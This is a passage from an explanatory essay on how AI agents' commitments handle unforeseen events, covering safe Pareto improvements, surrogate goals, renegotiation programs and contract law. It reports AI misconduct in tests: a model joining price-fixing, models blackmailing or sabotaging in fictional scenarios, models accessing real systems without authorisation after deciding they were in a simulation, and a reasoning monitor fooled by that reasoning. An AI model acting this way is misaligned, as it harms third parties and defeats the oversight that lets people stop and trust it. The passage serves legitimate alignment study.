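A commitment written in payoffs also needs a figure for how much Alice would lose in a crash. If she would lose *L* in a crash and 1 by swerving, she should swerve when *p* is above 1/*L*. The threshold is 10% if she would lose 10 in a crash and 1% if she would lose 100. Suppose she discovers that a crash would block the only road to a hospital, and she has never considered how much that matters to her. She then has no *L* to put into the formula, so the commitment has the same gap as one written in acts.

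Alice could work out a new value for *L* after the discovery. But Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its probabilities. If she may revise both, she can justify almost any change of policy, and other drivers have little reason to take her commitment seriously. But if she may not revise her values, she has to treat the blocked road as if it didn't matter.

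### Making the conflict less harmful

Agents can also keep their commitments but arrange for clashes between those commitments to do less damage. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it.

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each government lets a delegate decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country without an army risks invasion, so sending one is better whatever the other country does. If both delegates demand the desert, the countries go to war.

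The governments could jointly tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. They could enforce the second instruction by, for example, cutting the delegates' pay if their demands clash. Each government's instructions take effect only if the other government gives the same ones. Otherwise, a country could cheat by sending its army.

| What the delegates do | Payoffs under the usual instructions | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
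|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should bargain just as hard, but a clash no longer hurts either country. The governments don't need to know how likely war was. If each delegate would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

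Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates ignore any option that another option always beats, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions are mild compared with predicting what the delegates will do.

A bigger worry is that a government expecting conflict to be harmless may appoint a more aggressive delegate. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but it has not settled how they would check this.

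A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that cares as much about preventing a harmless substitute threat as about preventing the real one. For example, an agent that guards a company's database could respond to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would to a threat to delete the database. If deleting the database would harm the blackmailer too, he will prefer to threaten the file. If the agent then refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, the company loses nothing important. The blackmailer would object to a policy of never giving in, but he has no reason to object to this arrangement. He must, however, believe that the agent treats the two threats alike.

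*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to apply the idea to a version of Chicken by involving an outsider. Each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The two drivers' payoffs therefore add up to 6 unless both dare, when they add up to −18.

The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", then instead of crashing they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9. Their incentives are the same as in the real game, but the outsider receives the value that a crash would have destroyed. The drivers sell the right to this payment before they play. If each writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and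 each driver gains about 0.33.

The parties in Maskin and Tirole's challenge game could cancel a fine before an outsider collected it. Here the outsider is a buyer who has already paid for the 24 and would be unlikely to give it up. However, the buyer must not be able to influence the game, and neither driver must learn anything from the price about how the other will play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the sale price until the game is over.

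They also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because payments give players something new to bargain over.

### Programs that renegotiate

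Agents that can read each other's code can build renegotiation into their commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its owner's favorite slot because it expects the other to yield to a firm commitment.

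A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program that it would use by default. It proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the other side is also using a renegotiation program. If not, it uses its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both sides used their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it looks up the improvement that each side would accept.
4. If the two improvements match, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it uses its default.

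In this example, both programs might propose the third slot, which gives each owner 1 instead of 0. An agent seems to risk nothing by using such a program. It does better if the proposals match, and as well as before if they differ or the other side won't renegotiate. This holds only if other agents don't punish the agent for being willing to renegotiate.

The agents may still disagree about which improvement to choose, so the paper also considers programs that offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each agent is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example, each owner is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1. The agents may not agree on anything better, because an agent that offered the other side more might encourage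 it to hold out.

In Chicken, the guarantee is −1, the payoff from swerving while the other driver dares. If all crazy drivers used renegotiation programs, Alice would lose at most 1 when she met one, so always daring would be worth at least −*p* and she would never need to abandon it. If only half of them did, always daring would be worth at least −5.5*p*, and she should swerve only if *p* were above about 18%.

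But normal drivers may then stop swerving. A normal driver used to swerve because he would lose 10 in a crash. If he and Alice both renegotiate, he can dare and still lose no more than he would by swerving. Alice might then get −1 from him instead of 0, which is another case of renegotiation weakening an incentive. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this problem in general terms and thinks making the fallback conditional would solve it, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

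These programs have a clear advantage when something unforeseen happens, because they look for an improvement on whatever conflict arises and their designers don't have to list the possible causes. For example, two countries on the brink of war could accept a lottery that gave each a probability of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war, whatever caused the quarrel. But they would have to know those chances. The guarantee similarly assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code accurately and submit their programs at the same time. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that readable code may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting.

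Developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to make the next conflict less destructive. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. The AI would then have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

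## Who should fill the gaps in an AI agent's commitment?

An AI that has to judge for itself whether an exception applies is filling a gap in its own instructions. Its developer, its user, the other party to a deal or a court could fill it instead. The choice affects who will risk money on the agent's promises.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders custom air filters for $70,000. The manufacturer spends $30,000 on a mould that it can't use for anything else, and making the filters will cost it another $20,000. Then the hospital has to close a wing for a reason that nobody foresaw and the order doesn't mention. The filters would have been worth $100,000 to the hospital but are now worth much less.

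| Value of the filters now | Better for the two together | Hospital's choice, if it can cancel for nothing | Manufacturer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Make them | Cancel, avoiding a loss of $30,000 | Make them, for $50,000 above the remaining cost |
| $10,000 | Stop | Cancel, avoiding a loss of $60,000 | Make them, for $50,000 above the remaining cost |

The hospital and the manufacturer could renegotiate and reach the right decision in both cases, but the price would depend on who had the right to decide. If the filters are worth $40,000 and the hospital can cancel, an equal split of the remaining gain gives a price of $30,000. The manufacturer then loses $20,000 overall. If it expects this to happen often, it won't make the mould.

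| Who fills the gap | What they know best | What they are likely to want | Whose investment they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The details of the deal, and often the first signs of trouble | Whatever its training rewarded, which may be finishing the task | Depends on its training |
| The user | What the deal is worth to them | To save their own money | Their own |
| The developer | How the agent tends to behave | To avoid liability and bad publicity | Its own, in the agent |
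| The counterparty | Its own costs | To get what it was promised | Its own |
| A court or arbitrator | Only what the parties can prove | Usually nothing from the deal itself | Both sides', if it can measure them |

### Terms that nobody writes down

People fill most gaps in their contracts without asking anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot with a person hired to do the same job, moving boxes across a room. The robot's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior, gives it points only for boxes, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A person whose contract pays only for boxes still walks around the vase, because they know that if they broke it they might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed, though the contract mentions none of this.

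Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because law and culture supply such implied terms. Both sides can risk an incomplete agreement because both can predict roughly how other people would complete it. The employer can expect the worker to avoid the vase, and the worker can expect to be excused from finishing the job if the employer locks them out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way to align AI with human aims will need similar outside support. An AI agent would therefore have to learn to predict what the people around it would condemn, and to treat their disapproval as a reason not to act.

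They think giving the agent a list of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. A general rule to disturb things as little as possible wouldn't work either. Most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but they might not if the patients regard the vase as sacred. Predicting such judgments also differs from learning what the user wants. The hospital would like to cancel the filters without paying, but other businesses might condemn it for that.

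Implied terms can cover an event that the parties never conceived of, as long as somebody else has. The worker need not have imagined a vase, because the community already has views about breaking other people's things. Implied terms help less with an event that is new to everyone. No custom settles what two AI agents owe each other if they discover halfway through a negotiation that they are copies of the same model. Schwartz and Scott would also object that firms often want a judge to keep to the wording of their contract.

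Today's language models are trained on vast amounts of writing about human norms, so ignorance of those norms is probably less of a problem than it was in 2018. But an agent may still not follow a norm that it can describe. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic mentions that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

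Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider applying the economists' remedy of ownership to the agent. "Selling the firm" to an AI would mean rewarding it for the overall results of the business as well as for its own task. An agent that labels photographs for a social network might lose reward when its mistakes cause bad publicity. With this kind of reward, the hospital's agent would have a reason to protect the hospital's reputation with suppliers. It would still favor the hospital whenever that reputation was safe, so the manufacturer would have only limited protection.

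### Do models extend principles to new cases?

Developers can't train an agent on every possible gap, so they rely on it to apply what it has learned to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's models to do this. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

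| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also gave ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Examples of advice to users who faced dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test situations least, yet they worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best in a broader audit of its behavior. Training on situations close to the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how the company's models should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

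Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct came from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act through software tools instead, it seems to have behaved as its original training text had led it to expect an AI to behave in a dramatic story, so that science fiction supplied what contract law calls the default rules. Consistent with this, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

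Other researchers are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to influence a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The two kinds of document produced much the same results in realistic conversations and agent tasks. Documents about badly behaved AIs did make behavior worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

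Both findings can hold if reasons carry over to new cases better than examples do, but still unreliably. Neither set of experiments directly tests how an agent would complete a contract. Almost everyone condemns blackmail, so the model only has to apply a widely shared rule in an unfamiliar setting. But reasonable people could disagree about who should pay for the hospital's filters, so even a model with excellent principles would have to choose an answer.

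### When the premise of an instruction fails

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Like the LIBOR loans, the prompts contained definite instructions for a situation that their drafters had not considered.

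The models responded to the failed premise differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model investigated whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most of the replays Anthropic later ran from points in the transcript. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

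In the replays, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It apparently needed somebody to fill the gap about scope. Mythos 5 was harder to influence. Stronger signs that its environment was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

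Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. An agent mid-task may therefore be a poor judge of whether its instructions still apply, even if it is capable of judging well. A fresh copy might do better, provided it sees the evidence and not the agent's argument. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

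In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined in less depth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 targeted outside systems when it couldn't abort its task. This is an argument for giving every agent a way to stop. Agents may also need less reward for finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. For example, paying teachers for test scores can lead them to spend more time on test preparation and less on other teaching. Similarly, an agent whose training strongly rewards completed tasks has little reason to notice that a task no longer makes sense.

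Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. The tests also ran without the safeguards on its released products, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real environment.

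### Dividing the decisions between people and agents

If agents can't reliably fill every gap, they might fill only some. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing residual control rights by the kind of decision. Agents would make urgent local decisions, such as swerving to avoid an obstacle, and routine choices with clear measures of success and limited risk. They would also handle heavy calculation and choices that depend on information only they have. People would keep control of long-term strategy, new tasks that require value judgments, and decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm. An agent that was unsure would refer the decision to a person.

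This division assigns decisions according to what each side knows, so the hospital's staff would decide about the filters. But an unforeseen event can easily belong in both lists. If the agent has two seconds to prevent an irreversible loss, a person can't respond in time, yet the decision is too serious to leave to the agent. One answer is to let the agent take a temporary, reversible step and leave the final decision to a person. For example, the agent could ask the manufacturer to pause production for a day, though the manufacturer may want payment for the delay.

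The risks of small decisions can also add up. If an agent makes 1,000 routine choices and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. Miehling and colleagues ask how anyone could detect risk that accumulates this way. They also note that when agents set subtasks for other agents, the person's original instruction constrains each later step less than the one before.

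Referring more decisions to people has its own drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for unforeseen uses of personal data. A firm that decides for itself may exploit the people whose data it holds, but if those people decide, they tire of requests for consent and may refuse by default. The agent also influences the decisions it refers. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers formally sign off. If the hospital's agent offers only "cancel" and "accept delivery", nobody may think of asking for a smaller order.

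The proposal also relies on the agent to recognise which decisions belong to people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for help might indicate how far its aims differ from its user's, since a badly aligned agent loses more from human intervention. But they note that an agent could ask often about matters where it already agrees with people and not ask about the rest. A useful test would have to consider what the agent asks about as well as how often it asks.

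### Stopping an agent without breaking its promise

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which the magazine THE Journal described. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

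A rule like this directly addresses the behavior in the cybersecurity incidents, where models persisted too long. It also weakens threats, since an agent that anyone in charge can call off has something like the free exit that took away Alice's bargaining power in Chicken. But the same rule makes an agent's promises less valuable. The manufacturer gains $20,000 if the hospital's agent completes the order and loses the $30,000 mould if somebody stops the agent and nobody pays. The manufacturer should refuse the order if it thinks the chance of that loss is above 40%. At a 20% chance, it would have to raise its price from $70,000 to $82,500 to keep its average profit at $20,000.

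The hospital can keep the power to stop its agent if it remains responsible for what the agent promised. For example, the law could let the hospital cancel at any time but make it pay the $50,000 the manufacturer loses, which is the price minus the $20,000 the manufacturer no longer has to spend.

| Value of the filters now | Hospital's loss if it accepts delivery | Hospital's loss if it cancels and pays | Hospital's choice |
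|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | Accept delivery |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | Cancel |

The hospital now makes the right decision in both cases, and the manufacturer makes its $20,000 either way. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to invest in the mould and no reason to obstruct a cancellation. The agent's promise is credible even if the agent doesn't resist being stopped, because the manufacturer is relying on the hospital to pay, not on the agent to keep going.

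The payment is a form of the priced exit described earlier, with the price set by the other side's loss. A court has to find out what the manufacturer saved by stopping. If the manufacturer convinced the court that it had lost $65,000, the hospital would accept filters that weren't worth making. Full compensation also lets the manufacturer ignore the chance of a cancellation, so it may spend too much on the mould. And money is a poor substitute for some kinds of performance, such as keeping a patient's ventilator running. If an agent has promised to do that, people should probably have to arrange a replacement before they can stop the agent, except in an emergency.

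### Legal defaults for agents that trade

The hospital would normally owe that compensation under the UN's model law on automated contracting, which treats an agent's action as that of the person using it. This works partly like a penalty default, since a hospital that dislikes the rule has a reason to tell suppliers in advance what its agent may not do. But it can't warn them about a defect it doesn't know of. The developer is often better placed to discover such defects and can spread the cost over many customers, so under Posner and Rosenfield's test there is a case for letting the hospital recover some of its loss from the developer.

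An agent also needs access to the accounts it trades through, which a marketplace may refuse. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the theory of ownership to this problem and defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do what the holder may already do by hand. The holder must be able to revoke the delegation, and the agent can't exceed the holder's own permissions. The residual control right in dispute is the right to decide whether a person must operate the account.

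Their model has three parties: the user, the company providing the agent, and the platform. Each makes an investment that a contract can't specify. The parties then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each one the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform can block agents, the user and the provider can produce nothing together without its cooperation. If a protected right to delegate let them produce 30 without the platform, each of them would get 5 more in the bargaining and the platform would get 10 less.

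The user and the provider therefore invest more when the user has this right. But the provider doesn't bear all the harm that an unsafe agent does to the platform and to other people, so it invests too little in safety. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. The platform could exclude any agent that fails a published standard on matters such as security, user authorisation and audit records, but it couldn't exclude a compliant agent merely for being automated.

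| Who decides whether the agent may operate the account | Loss compared with the best possible result |
|---|---|
| The platform | 19.5% |
| The user | 17.5% |
| The user if the agent meets the standard, otherwise the platform | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the numbers behind these results to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any real platform. With these numbers, moving the decision from the platform to the user reduces the loss by only 2 percentage points. Certification reduces it much more because the standard forces the provider to invest more. But in the model, investment in safety and investment in usefulness are the same thing, so a stricter safety standard automatically produces a more capable agent. The totals also leave out the cost of certification, which would cancel its advantage over user control if it exceeded about 8% of the best possible result. The provider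 might also need a subsidy or other inducement to meet the best standard.

Another version of the model includes only user control and platform control, and assumes greater risks and a provider that puts only 15% of its investment into security. User control does better in about 54% of the cases and platform control in the rest. User control tends to do better when the agent's abilities contribute more to the result, and platform control when the platform's infrastructure does. A single default for shopping sites, banks and social networks would therefore probably suit some of them badly.

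Certification can settle in advance which agents may trade, but courts will still have to handle individual trades that go wrong. Under the optional Article 8 of the UN model law, the outcome can depend on what the other party knew, just as the Quoine case depended on what the programmer knew. If a language model makes the other party's decisions, a court might look to its written reasoning, but the cybersecurity incidents are a reason for caution. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After running replays and examining the models' internal activity, it decided that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. A court will rarely have as much evidence, so it would often do better to ask, as Mance did in his dissent, what a reasonable trader would have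 thought on learning of the trade.
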